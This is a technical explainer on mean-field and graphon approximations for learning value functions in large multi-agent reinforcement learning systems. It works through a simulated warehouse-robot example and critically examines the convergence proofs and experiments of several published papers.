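# Mean-field and graphon approximations for learning value functions in large multi-agent systems

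## Why does learning a value function become infeasible as agents are added?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots, vehicles in traffic or substations on a power grid, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Many methods learn a value function, which gives the future reward that follows from each choice in each situation. For a single agent with few situations and choices, the value function fits in a small table. For a team, the table needs an entry for every combination of all the agents' situations and choices, and each new agent multiplies the number of combinations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the usual name for this problem, the curse of dimensionality, to a 1957 work by the mathematician Richard Bellman.

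Mean-field approximations replace the other agents with their distribution over situations. Graphon approximations allow some agents to have more influence than others, and subsampling methods estimate the distribution from a few agents. All three approximate the same problem, whose parts are easiest to see with one agent.

### One agent

The standard model is the Markov decision process. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that scales down later rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

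*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a warehouse of 25 robots, which serves as a running example here. Each robot is idle, in transit or working, and its action is the state it will try to enter next. At each step, a robot receives a reward of 10 if idle, 5 if in transit and 20 if working, minus 5 if it chooses to work. An attempt to become idle or go into transit succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays in its current state. An attempt to work also succeeds with probability 0.9 if no other robot is working, and a failure leaves the robot in transit. Crowding lowers both the reward and the chance of success, but suppose for now that one robot is alone in the warehouse.

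The discount factor γ is 0.95, so a reward 14 steps away counts a little under half as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 20 steps here and roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

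Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

The best policy has the largest Q-function, written Q⋆. Whoever has Q⋆ can act optimally by looking up the current state and taking the action with the largest entry. For the lone robot the table has nine entries, which follow from the rules above:

| Current state | Choose idle | Choose transit | Choose work |
|---|---|---|---|
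| Idle | 258.4 | 254.2 | 261.5 |
| In transit | 253.0 | 248.7 | 256.5 |
| Working | 269.4 | 265.1 | 271.5 |

A working robot that chooses work again receives only 15 now, compared with 20 if it chooses idle. Work still has the higher Q-value because the robot will probably earn the higher wage again at the next step.

### Why repeated updates converge

The Bellman operator T turns one Q-function into another. It replaces each entry by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

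(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ], where s′ follows P(· | s, a).

Q⋆ is the function that T leaves unchanged. Value iteration finds it by starting from any table, such as all zeros, and applying T repeatedly. For the lone robot, the first update gives only the immediate rewards, so idling looks best for a working robot, 20 against 15. After the second update, work has the higher value, 32.6 against 30.5.

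The procedure settles down because T is a γ-contraction: it brings any two tables closer together by at least the factor γ. Write ‖Q‖ for the largest absolute entry of a table. For two tables Q₁ and Q₂ the reward terms cancel, and at every entry

|TQ₁(s, a) − TQ₂(s, a)| = γ · |E[ max Q₁(s′, ·) − max Q₂(s′, ·) ]| ≤ γ · E[ max over a′ of |Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₂(s′, a′)| ] ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

The middle step holds because if no number in a list changes by more than some amount, neither does the maximum of the list. T cannot have two different fixed points, because it would have to shrink the distance between them while leaving both where they are. By Banach's fixed point theorem, a fixed point exists and the updates converge to it from any start. After t updates, the error is at most γᵗ times the initial error.

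In the warehouse no reward exceeds 20 in size, so no entry of Q⋆ exceeds 20/(1 − 0.95) = 400. Starting from a table of zeros, the 250 updates that Anand and colleagues used reduce the error to about 0.001. Chen and colleagues give a general bound of (1/(1 − γ)) · log(‖Q₀ − Q⋆‖/ε) updates to reach an accuracy of ε, where Q₀ is the starting table. This bound does not depend on the numbers of states and actions, so adding agents need not increase the number of updates, but learning becomes harder because each update gets larger.

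### The table for a team

When n agents act together, their joint state is the list (s₁, …, sₙ) and their joint action is the list (a₁, …, aₙ). In the cooperative setting, the team's reward is the average of the individual rewards, so it stays within the same bounds however large the team grows. A planner who chooses the whole joint action faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the single-agent Bellman operator and contraction proof still apply, with these longer lists as the states and actions.

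The joint Q-table has (|S||A|)ⁿ entries, where n is the number of agents and |S| and |A| count one agent's states and actions. For 25 robots with 3 states and 3 actions each, that is 9²⁵, or about 7 × 10²³. A machine that filled in a billion entries a second would need about 23 million years to update every entry once, even if finding the maximum over the 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) joint actions took no time. Adding one more robot would make the update take nine times as long.

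Carmona and Laurière (2026) note in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that training a neural network to predict the table's entries cuts storage, but that exploring joint actions and learning to coordinate can still take a great deal of data and computation as the team grows. Azar and Munos (2012) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that learning Q⋆ to accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of N log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²) simulated transitions, where N is the number of state-action pairs, and that no algorithm can do better on every problem of that size. Later work, which Chen and colleagues survey, showed that standard Q-learning falls short of the optimum in some regimes, while algorithms that first estimate the transition rule can be statistically optimal even when data are scarce, though the factor N remains in the number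 of transitions they need.

The lower bound concerns problems with no special structure, though, and a warehouse full of identical robots has plenty.

### Counting robots instead of naming them

Suppose the robots are interchangeable, meaning they have the same states, actions, rewards and transition rules, and each responds to the others only through how many of them are doing what. Then swapping the names of two robots changes neither the team's reward nor the transition probabilities. Value iteration starts from a table of zeros, which is also unchanged by such a swap. Each application of T preserves this symmetry, because T combines the table only with the reward and transition rule, so Q⋆ is symmetric too. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this symmetry to show that learning on counts performs exactly the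 same updates as learning on the full joint table, so this step involves no approximation.

We therefore only need to record one robot's own state and action and a histogram of the other 24 robots over the nine state-action pairs. Each histogram corresponds to one way of arranging 24 robots and 8 dividers in a row, with the dividers splitting the robots into nine groups. The dividers can occupy any 8 of the 32 positions, so there are C(32, 8) = 10,518,300 histograms. The robot's own pair has nine possible values, so the table has about 95 million entries. At eight bytes each, they take roughly 760 megabytes, which fits on a laptop.

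Even the number of histograms becomes too large as the population grows. With nine state-action pairs, it grows roughly like n⁸/40,320, reaching about 3.3 × 10¹¹ for 100 robots and 2.55 × 10¹⁹ for 1,000. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu give the growth as n to the power |S||A|, which is n⁹ here. Their exponent is one higher than necessary because the nine counts must add up to the known total, so eight of them determine the ninth.

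The number of histograms is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with the number of state-action pairs. If each of the 25 robots had one more state and one more action, there would be 16 pairs, and the other 24 robots would have C(39, 15) possible histograms, about 25 billion.

The simulated warehouse differs from this picture in two ways. First, each robot's rewards and transitions depend on the other robots' states but not their actions, so Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues store histograms over the three states alone. For 24 robots, there are only C(26, 2) = 325 such histograms. This works only if some rule supplies the other robots' actions, because those actions still affect their next states. Second, the robots stand at fixed points on a five-by-five grid and respond only to others within a certain radius, so they are not interchangeable, and a histogram of all the robots would misrepresent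 each one's surroundings.

### Learning from a simulator

The Bellman operator contains an expectation over next states, and a learner usually does not have the transition rule from which to compute it. Most of the theory in this field assumes a generative simulator, a program that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about. The learner asks m times and puts the average in place of the expectation:

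(T̂Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ/m) · [ max Q(s′₁, ·) + … + max Q(s′ₘ, ·) ].

Suppose a robot tries to work while 6 of the 24 others are working. Crowding cuts its chance of success to 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.7. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues make 50 calls per update, which would return about 35 successes here, and the estimated chance would typically be off by about 0.065. Halving that error takes 200 calls. The error that such estimates leave in the Q-function is called Bellman noise.

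A simulator of this kind is a strong assumption because it can supply any situation on request. A learner in a real warehouse would see only the situations that arose there and would have to steer the robots towards the rare ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore calls planning with a simulator strictly easier than learning from a single run of experience. Even with a simulator, though, the learner must query every entry of the table, and 9²⁵ entries are too many to query.

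### Training together, acting apart

A planner who sees all 25 robots and directs each of them at every step needs fast and reliable communication. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the most common compromise. The learner may use all information during training, including the states and actions of all agents, but in operation each agent chooses its actions using only what it can observe. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this training usually takes place in a simulator because the central information is available there.

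In the warehouse, a robot that observes its own state and a histogram of the other robots' states can be in 3 × 325 = 975 situations, while the planner must handle about 850 billion joint states. The robot can easily store and run a rule for 975 situations on board.

Teams can do worse when each agent acts only on local information. Suppose two idle robots see the same thing and follow the same rule, and the team does best if exactly one of them goes to work. A planner can send one. The robots can at best toss a coin each, and with fair coins exactly one of them goes only half the time. Acting locally doesn't make the training any smaller either. Carmona and Laurière warn that the training stage often still depends on joint actions and the global state, so it can still require the exponentially large table.

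### What an error in the counts costs

Every method that replaces the exact counts with an approximation that takes less computation needs a way to measure the error and how much harm it does.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose 12 of the 24 other robots are idle, 6 are in transit and 6 are working, and an estimate gives 10, 6 and 8. The differences are 2/24, 0 and 2/24, so the distance is 1/12, or about 0.083. This is the share of robots that would have to change state to turn one histogram into the other. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, in this case that a randomly chosen robot is working.

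Lipschitz continuity limits the harm from a mistaken estimate. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. An attempt to work succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8m, with a floor of 0.1, where m is the share of others at work. This probability is 0.8-Lipschitz in total variation distance. The mistaken estimate above shifts it from 0.70 to about 0.63, a change of 0.8/12.

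The reward is far more sensitive. A working robot receives 20 × (1 − 5m), with a floor of 8, where m is the share of others at work. Its reward drops from 20 to 8 as m rises from zero to 12 per cent, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 100. Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues prove an error bound for their sampling method on the assumption that this constant is at most twice the largest reward, or 40 here, so the reward in their own warehouse violates the assumption.

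Discounting then magnifies the mistake. Chen and colleagues show that if every reward is off by at most ε while the transitions stay the same, Q⋆ is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε in the warehouse. Miscounting one of the 24 robots at every step can shift the distribution by 1/24, a working robot's reward by about 4.2, and its Q-value by as much as 83.

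## How does a mean field stand in for all the other agents?

The histogram of the other 24 robots is a mean field in the simplest sense, an average over a finite population. Researchers also use the term for two problems with infinitely many agents. In mean-field control, a planner chooses one rule for every agent to maximise the average reward. In a mean-field game, each agent maximises its own reward, and a solution is an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own rule. A method that solves one problem can give the wrong answer to the other.

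### When the planner and the agents disagree

In a one-step version of the warehouse with infinitely many robots, the rewards are as before. An idle robot gets 10 and a working one gets 20 × (1 − 5m), where m is the share of robots at work. However, choosing work now carries no extra penalty and never fails.

If each robot pursues its own reward, robots go on switching to work as long as it pays more than 10. They stop at m = 0.10, where both choices pay 10, so the average reward is 10. A planner instead maximises the average

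m · 20(1 − 5m) + (1 − m) · 10 = 10 + 10m − 100m²,

which peaks at m = 0.05 with a value of 10.25. At this point a working robot receives 15, so any idle robot would gain 5 by switching. The planner keeps it idle because its switch would cost the robots already at work 5 between them.

The price of anarchy measures this gap between equilibrium and optimum. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the two solutions coincide only in degenerate cases. In one of its examples, also with infinitely many agents, the optimum is better by a factor of 4/3, compared with 1.025 here.

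Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, write the game and the control problem with the same objective. Let J(π; μ) be the expected discounted reward of one agent that follows rule π while the population's distribution follows the path μ. In the game, the agent picks the best π for a fixed μ, and an equilibrium also requires that μ = μ^π, the path produced when everyone follows π. In the control problem, μ changes with π, so the planner maximises J(π; μ^π). Their learning algorithm can find either solution, depending on the ratio of its two learning rates.

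### Replacing the neighbours by their average action

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the finite-population average to learning. Each agent in their model has its own reward and observes the joint state s and the other agents' previous actions. Its Q-function would need an entry for every joint action, and Yang and colleagues avoid this in two steps.

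They first assume that agent i's Q-function is an average of pairwise terms, one for each of its d neighbours j:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = (1/d) · Σⱼ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ).

The pairwise assumption rules out effects that depend on combinations of neighbours. Suppose a robot can move a crate only if both of its neighbours help, and moving it is worth 1. Pairwise terms that give 0 when neither helps and 1 when both do must give ½ when one helps, but the true value is 0. *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) identifies this assumption as a possible source of significant error.

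The next step replaces each neighbour's action with the average. Write an action as a list with a 1 in the chosen position, so that "idle" is (1, 0, 0). The mean action ā is the average of the neighbours' lists, which is simply the share of neighbours choosing each action. Each neighbour's action is then ā plus a deviation δⱼ, and a Taylor expansion around ā gives

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + ∇Qᵢ · δⱼ + ½Rⱼ,

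where the remainder Rⱼ collects the second-order effect of the deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so the gradient terms cancel when we average over the neighbours:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + (1/2d) · Σⱼ Rⱼ ≈ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā).

With 24 neighbours and three actions, using the mean action reduces the table from about 850 billion entries per joint state to 975. The approximation doesn't reduce the number of joint states, which is still 850 billion, and Yang and colleagues used neural networks where a table would not fit. The mean action also doesn't show which neighbour took which action, which matters when the neighbours are in different states.

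### A bounded error, but no rate

Yang and colleagues prove that each remainder Rⱼ lies between −2M and 2M, where M limits how fast the gradient of the pairwise Q-function can change. The error from dropping the remainders is therefore at most M. This bound does not depend on n or d, so it does not show that the approximation improves as agents are added.

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to cancel, but it does not prove this, and it is not always true. Suppose the pairwise function is ½M times the squared length of aⱼ, and half the neighbours choose one action and half another. Every remainder then equals M/2, so none cancel, and the error, which is half the average remainder, is M/4 for any number of neighbours. For mean-field control, *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) later bounded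 the gap between the limit and the n-agent system by a constant divided by √n.

### The update rule and its convergence proof

After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the observed state, action and mean action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, ā) + α · [rᵢ + γ vᵢ(s′)].

Here α is the learning rate and vᵢ(s′) is the expected Q-value at s′ when all agents choose actions by their current policies. These policies are random, and a temperature parameter sets how random they are. Each agent's policy depends on its neighbours' mean action, which depends on their policies. The algorithm handles this circularity by alternating between drawing actions using the last mean action and computing the next mean action from the new actions.

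In a toy game, nine agents sit on a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around, and each chooses up or down. An agent's reward is the number of its four neighbours that match its choice, minus 2. The game has no states, so the update has no discounted term. If an entry in the value table is 0.82, the learning rate is 0.1 and all four neighbours match, the entry rises to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) ≈ 0.94.

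Yang and colleagues state a theorem that these updates converge to the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium of the original game. It makes three main assumptions:

- The learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy keeps exploring but becomes greedy in the limit, which for these policies means that the temperature falls to zero.
- At every point in training, the one-step game defined by the current Q-values has an equilibrium that is either the best outcome for all agents or a saddle point, where no agent gains by deviating and none loses when the others deviate.

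Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about equilibria is strong, though they found that learning converged in practice without it. The temperature is a more serious problem. The proof needs the loop between policies and mean actions to be a contraction, and the appendix establishes this only for temperatures above K/2, where K measures how strongly the Q-function responds to actions. But the theorem requires the temperature to fall to zero, which is outside that range.

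This is hard to repair because a contraction has only one fixed point, while in the toy game "all up" and "all down" are both self-sustaining at low temperatures. The theorem is also stated as convergence to the exact equilibrium values, yet it has no term for the dropped remainders.

### What the experiments tested

In the Gaussian squeeze, n agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 9, and the score is x · exp(−(x − 400)²/200²), where x is their total. With 100 agents, all six methods that Yang and colleagues compared did well. This is a weak test, because random picks total about 450 and the score peaks when the total is about 445. With 500 or 1,000 agents, random picks total about 2,250 or 4,500, where the score is practically zero. In these larger games, mean-field Q-learning and a mean-field actor-critic method, which trains a separate network for the policy, both found a good allocation,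 while the four methods without a mean field failed to learn.

Another test used the Ising model from physics, in which magnetic spins on a 20-by-20 grid tend to align with their neighbours. Mean-field Q-learning closely matched a standard physics simulation, including the temperature of about 1.2 at which the spins stop aligning.

In both tests, the reward depends on the other agents only through their average action, so replacing them with that average loses nothing. The results are therefore evidence about the learning procedure rather than the approximation.

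The battle game is a harder test of the approximation. Two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid, and an agent receives a reward of 5 for a kill and loses 0.1 when attacked. Over 2,000 rounds, mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. But independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field actor-critic method, so adding a mean field did not make up for using actor-critic instead of Q-learning. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256.

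### A decision problem whose state is a distribution

Yang and colleagues' method keeps a finite number of agents, each with its own Q-function. Mean-field control instead has a single planner, whose state is the distribution μ of the robots over three states: idle, in transit and working. The planner's action is a rule h, where h(a | s) is the probability that a robot in state s chooses action a.

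Suppose 50 per cent of the robots are idle, 25 per cent are in transit and 25 per cent are working, and that all robots affect one another equally. An attempt to work then succeeds with probability 0.7. Under the planner's rule, one idle robot in five tries to work and the rest stay idle, robots in transit try to become idle, and working robots try to keep working. So 35 per cent of all robots try to work, with 24.5 per cent succeeding and 10.5 per cent ending up in transit. Of the 25 per cent already in transit, 22.5 per cent of all robots become idle and 2.5 per cent stay in transit. The next distribution is 62.5 per cent idle, 13 per cent in transit and 24.5 per cent working.

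In a finite warehouse, luck would push these shares up or down. With infinitely many robots, the law of large numbers makes them exact, so the next distribution is a deterministic function of the current one and the rule:

Φ(μ, h)(s′) = Σ over s and a of μ(s) · h(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ).

The average reward r̂(μ, h) is the same kind of sum, with r(s, a, μ) in place of the transition probability. In the example it is 6.5. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning*, prove that the optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation

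Q(μ, h) = r̂(μ, h) + γ · max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h), h′).

This is the single-agent equation with μ in place of the state and h in place of the action. It has no expectation over next states because μ and h determine the next distribution. The update is still a γ-contraction, so if rewards are bounded, the equation has exactly one bounded solution.

The size of this problem does not depend on the number of robots. With three states, μ is always a point in a triangle. But the triangle contains infinitely many points, so a learner has to divide it into cells or fit a function over it.

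The rule h must also be allowed to randomise. In the one-step warehouse, the best outcome puts 5 per cent of the identical robots to work, but a deterministic rule gives them all the same action, so it can only send all of them or none.

### Why one robot's Q-function is not enough

It is tempting to keep the ordinary table Q(s, a) for a single representative agent. Gu and colleagues show what goes wrong in an example with two states, 0 and 1, where an agent can stay or try to move. Its reward depends on its own state, the population's average state and the distance between the population's distribution and a target. They ran ordinary Q-learning for 10,000 steps from three starting populations:

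| Share starting in state 0 | State 0, stay | State 0, move | State 1, stay | State 1, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.41 | −4.41 | −3.24 | −3.58 |
| 50% | −4.56 | −4.36 | −3.45 | −3.45 |
| 99% | −4.87 | −4.69 | −3.78 | −3.78 |

The learned values, and so the action they favour, depend on where the population started. In state 0, moving looks better than staying if half the population started there, but the two tie if only 1 per cent did. The same state and action lead to different rewards in different populations, but the table has only one entry for each state-action pair.

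Adding μ to the table's inputs is not enough to find the planner's optimum if the action is still that of a single robot. In an infinite population, one robot's choice leaves μ unchanged, so comparing its actions at a fixed μ gives its best response to the crowd. In the one-step warehouse, at the planner's optimum of m = 0.05, work has the higher value, 15 against 10. If all the robots therefore chose work, they would leave the optimum. To find it, a learner has to compare whole rules and account for how each one changes the population.

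A table of single-agent values Q(s, a) is enough when neither rewards nor transitions depend on the population. Gu and colleagues show that Q(μ, h) is then the average of those values, weighted by μ(s) · h(a | s).

### Shocks that hit everyone

The deterministic dynamics require the randomness affecting each robot to be independent of the randomness affecting the others. A power cut that stops work throughout the warehouse does not average out, however many robots there are. Carmona and Laurière call such shocks common noise. Their running example is a network of computers, each either defended or undefended and either infected or not. A change in the intensity of attacks shifts the whole distribution of states at once.

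Suppose that at each step there is a 10 per cent chance of a power cut that makes every attempt to work fail. Under the rule above, the next distribution is still 62.5, 13 and 24.5 per cent if the power stays on. In a power cut, all the robots that try to work end up in transit, and the shares are 62.5, 37.5 and 0. The Bellman equation therefore needs an expectation over the shared shock ε:

Q(μ, h) = r̂(μ, h) + γ · E[ max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h, ε), h′) ].

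The planner has to value the two outcomes separately and then average the values. Averaging the distributions first would put about 22 per cent of the robots at work, which never happens.

Common noise also means that the planner generally has to observe the population or the shocks. Without it, the planner can work out the whole future path of μ from the starting distribution and give the robots a schedule of rules in advance. Common noise makes that path random, so the best rule generally depends on the current distribution. Mathematically, μ becomes a conditional distribution given the shared shocks so far.

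Carmona and Laurière prove that if the state and action spaces are compact and the reward and dynamics are continuous, some fixed map from distributions to rules is optimal. The planner can therefore act optimally without choosing between rules at random, although the chosen rule may still tell individual robots to randomise. During learning, random choices between rules help the planner explore. Each choice affects the whole population at once, so this randomness does not average out.

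## How is a value function on distributions learned, and does the learning converge?

The Bellman equation for an infinite warehouse has exactly one bounded solution, but no finite table can hold it, because the three shares in a distribution μ can take any values that add up to one, and so can the probabilities in a rule h. A learner has to store finitely many values and estimate the others from them.

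### A grid of distributions

With a spacing of 0.1, a grid point gives each state a share of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These points are the possible histograms of 10 robots, so with three states there are C(12, 2) = 66 of them. A spacing of 0.05 gives the histograms of 20 robots, of which there are 231. The count rises quickly with the number of states:

| States | Spacing 0.1 | Spacing 0.05 |
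|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 286 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10,626 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 10,015,005 |

The rules must also be put on a grid. A rule gives each state its own distribution over three actions, so a spacing of 0.1 allows 66³ = 287,496 rules. The full table has 66⁴ entries, or about 19 million, and halving the spacing raises this to 2.8 billion.

Deterministic rules need far fewer entries, 1,782 at a spacing of 0.1, because there are only 27 of them. But the best rule may have to randomise, as it did when the planner wanted 5 per cent of identical robots at work.

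### Q-learning on the grid

Carmona and Laurière run ordinary Q-learning on such a table. Written with rewards instead of their costs, each update has three steps:

1. Pick a distribution μ and a rule h from the grid. The simulator returns the average reward r̂ and the next distribution.
2. Round the next distribution to the nearest grid point, μ′.
3. Move the entry Q(μ, h) towards r̂ + γ · max Q(μ′, ·), by a fraction that shrinks with each visit to that entry.

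In the last section's example, shares of 50, 25 and 25 per cent turned into 62.5, 13 and 24.5, which round to 60, 15 and 25 on a grid with spacing 0.05. Rounding can also hide slow changes. If a rule moves 2 per cent of the robots from idle to working at each step, rounding puts them back every time, so the population in the table never changes.

Carmona and Laurière prove that, after enough updates, the table's error is with high probability at most

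ε + L·d + L·d′/(1 − γ) + γ·K·d/(1 − γ).

Here d is the largest distance from any distribution to the grid, and d′ is the same for rules. K and L are the Lipschitz constants of the best achievable value and of the Q-function. Each term has its own cause:

- ε is what remains of the learning error, and more updates reduce it.
- L·d comes from looking up the nearest grid point instead of the actual distribution.
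- L·d′/(1 − γ) comes from restricting the planner to rules on the grid.
- γ·K·d/(1 − γ) comes from rounding the population at every step. With γ = 0.95 the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is 19.

Only a finer grid reduces the last three.

The theorem assumes that K is finite, which is guaranteed if γc < 1, where c is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two distributions or two rules. With γ = 0.95, c must be below about 1.05, but it is larger than that in the warehouse. Suppose idle robots stay idle and working robots try to keep working. If all the robots start out working, 10 per cent are still working after one step. If 90 per cent start out working and the rest are idle, 16.2 per cent are working after one step. The distance between the two populations grows by a factor of 1.4. K may still be finite, but this condition doesn't guarantee it. Carmona and Laurière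 also cover a weaker form of continuity, under which the error shrinks more slowly as the grid gets finer.

Even with the most favourable learning rate, the number of updates in the theorem grows with roughly the 4.3rd power of the table's size. For 19 million entries, that factor alone is about 10³¹. The number is this large mostly because of how the theorem is proved, not because the problem is that hard. Azar and Munos showed that the best possible methods with a simulator need a number of transitions only proportional to the table's size.

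The theorem also requires the learner to visit every entry regularly. With a simulator, the learner can easily do this by looping through the table. A learner that follows one population through time may not, even if it sometimes picks rules at random.

### The cybersecurity example

Carmona and Laurière test the method on their computer network. Each computer is in one of four states (defended or not, infected or not), and the planner decides for each state whether to switch the computers' protection level, so there are 16 deterministic rules. The cost per unit of time is 0.3 for a defended computer and 0.5 for an infected one. A grid with spacing 1/30 gives 5,456 distributions and 87,296 table entries. Each episode lasts 50 steps of length 0.2, with a discount factor of 0.25 per step.

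Carmona and Laurière compare three ways of training. The first updates every entry in every round using exact expectations, the second updates one rule per distribution from a single simulated transition, and the third updates only the entries that a simulated population passes through. From four starting distributions, all three steer the network to the same steady state. Their paths differ somewhat from a reference solution computed from differential equations, which Carmona and Laurière attribute to the grid. The methods also worked when the intensity of attacks varied at random for the whole network.

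This test is easy because defending is never worthwhile at these parameter values. Defended computers recover at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4, but hackers infect them at a rate of 0.24 instead of 0.18, and infected computers also infect them faster. With such heavy discounting, a recovery saves less than 0.08 in future costs, so the faster recovery saves less than 0.01 per unit of time, while defending costs 0.3. The best rule is to drop all defences whatever the distribution. The example therefore can't show whether the table learns to respond to the population, which is the reason for including μ in the table.

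### Averaging over neighbours instead of rounding

*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* replaces rounding with kernel regression, which estimates a value as a weighted average of the values at nearby grid points. Suppose the weights fall linearly to zero at a distance of 0.05. The distribution 62.5%, 13%, 24.5% has two neighbours within range, 60%, 15%, 25% with weight 0.62 and 65%, 10%, 25% with weight 0.38. Their weighted average is 61.9%, 13.1%, 25%, which is much closer to the true distribution than either neighbour.

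The MFC-K-Q algorithm first explores until it has collected at least one transition near every pair of distribution and rule on the grid, then averages the rewards and next distributions near each pair. After that, it repeatedly applies the Bellman update to the whole table, using the kernel to estimate values when the next distribution falls between grid points.

Without common noise, an infinite population moves deterministically. There is no noise to average out, so one visit to each pair is enough and the learning rate can be 1. The kernel takes a weighted average, which never exceeds its largest input, so it preserves the γ-contraction. The distance to the final table therefore shrinks by at least a factor of γ in each round.

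The final table still differs from the true Q-function, and the published bound on this difference does not shrink as the grid gets finer. The bound multiplies the grid distance d by the Lipschitz constant of the kernel weights, which grows like 1/d because the weights have to fall to zero within a distance of about d. The proof can be repaired by using the Lipschitz constant of the Q-function instead, which the theorem's assumptions already guarantee is finite. This gives a bound on the total error that is proportional to d.

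The stretching condition γc < 1 is harder to avoid. The theorem takes c = 2b + 1, where b is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. In the warehouse b is 0.8, so γ would have to be below 0.385. At γ = 0.95, b would have to be under 0.027, so the robots could hardly affect one another's movements.

### How long exploration takes

If the learner cannot query a simulator at will, it must steer the population near every pair on the grid. The paper assumes that some sequence of at most M rules can move the population from any distribution close to any other. Suppose the grid has N pairs and R rules, and the learner explores at random with probability p.

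To reach a particular pair, the learner needs the right sequence of M rules and then the pair's own rule. Random exploration produces this sequence with probability at least (p/R)^(M+1). If j pairs are still unvisited, the chance of reaching a new one in the next M + 1 steps is at least j times as large. Adding up the expected waits as j falls from N to 1 gives at most about

(M + 1) · (R/p)^(M+1) · log N

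steps. The number of agents n appears nowhere in this formula, and this is the sense in which the sample complexity does not depend on n. The bound is still very large. With three states and three actions, R grows like the sixth power of 1/d. If M is 2, halving d multiplies the bound by about 2¹⁸, or 262,000. A later remark in the paper that about log(1/d) samples suffice does not follow from this theorem.

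The warehouse violates the assumption, because no rule can put more than 90 per cent of the robots to work. A simulator avoids this problem by letting the learner query each pair directly, as in the paper's experiment. Each sample there is also a transition of an infinite population. With 25 real robots, the next distribution would be random, so one visit to a pair would no longer be enough to determine it.

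In the experiment, many senders share a link whose capacity they don't know, and packets are lost when they send too much. The learned values settled within 15 rounds at a discount factor of 0.5. With 65 or more senders, kernel averaging gave an average reward of 1.4, against 1.07 for rounding to the nearest grid point. With more than 40 senders, MFC-K-Q also beat three existing algorithms, but the deep-learning method Deep PPQ did best with fewer than 35.

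The method worked in this experiment, but the results do not test the theorem because its condition does not hold there. The theorem requires b < 0.5 when γ = 0.5. Just above the link's capacity, the probability of losing a packet rises 2.5 times as fast as the average sending rate, so b is at least 1.25.

### Learning the dynamics instead

Both methods treat each pair of distribution and rule as a separate thing to learn. In the warehouse, this wastes data because the main unknown is a single curve that gives the chance of starting work for each share already working. Once the learner has this curve, it can compute Φ for every distribution.

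Pásztor, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach in an algorithm called M³-UCRL. It learns a function f(s, a, μ) that predicts one agent's next state, up to random noise. Learning takes place in episodes of H steps that all start from the same distribution. Before each episode, the algorithm finds the set of dynamics plausible given the data so far, then picks the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable dynamics in that set.

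This optimism drives exploration. If a policy looks good only because the learner knows little about part of the state space, trying it produces data there. Either the policy is good, or the set of plausible dynamics shrinks.

Pásztor and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with always using the best policy. With high probability it is at most of order

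β · Λ^(H−1) · √(H³ · T · I),

leaving out the Lipschitz constants of the reward and policy. I measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, β sets the width of the plausible set, and Λ limits how much errors in the dynamics grow from one step to the next. Λ itself increases with β, so the average regret per episode is sure to fall to zero only if the whole product β · Λ^(H−1) · √I grows more slowly than √T. The bound contains no n, whereas an earlier bound for separately modelled agents grows like n^(H/2).

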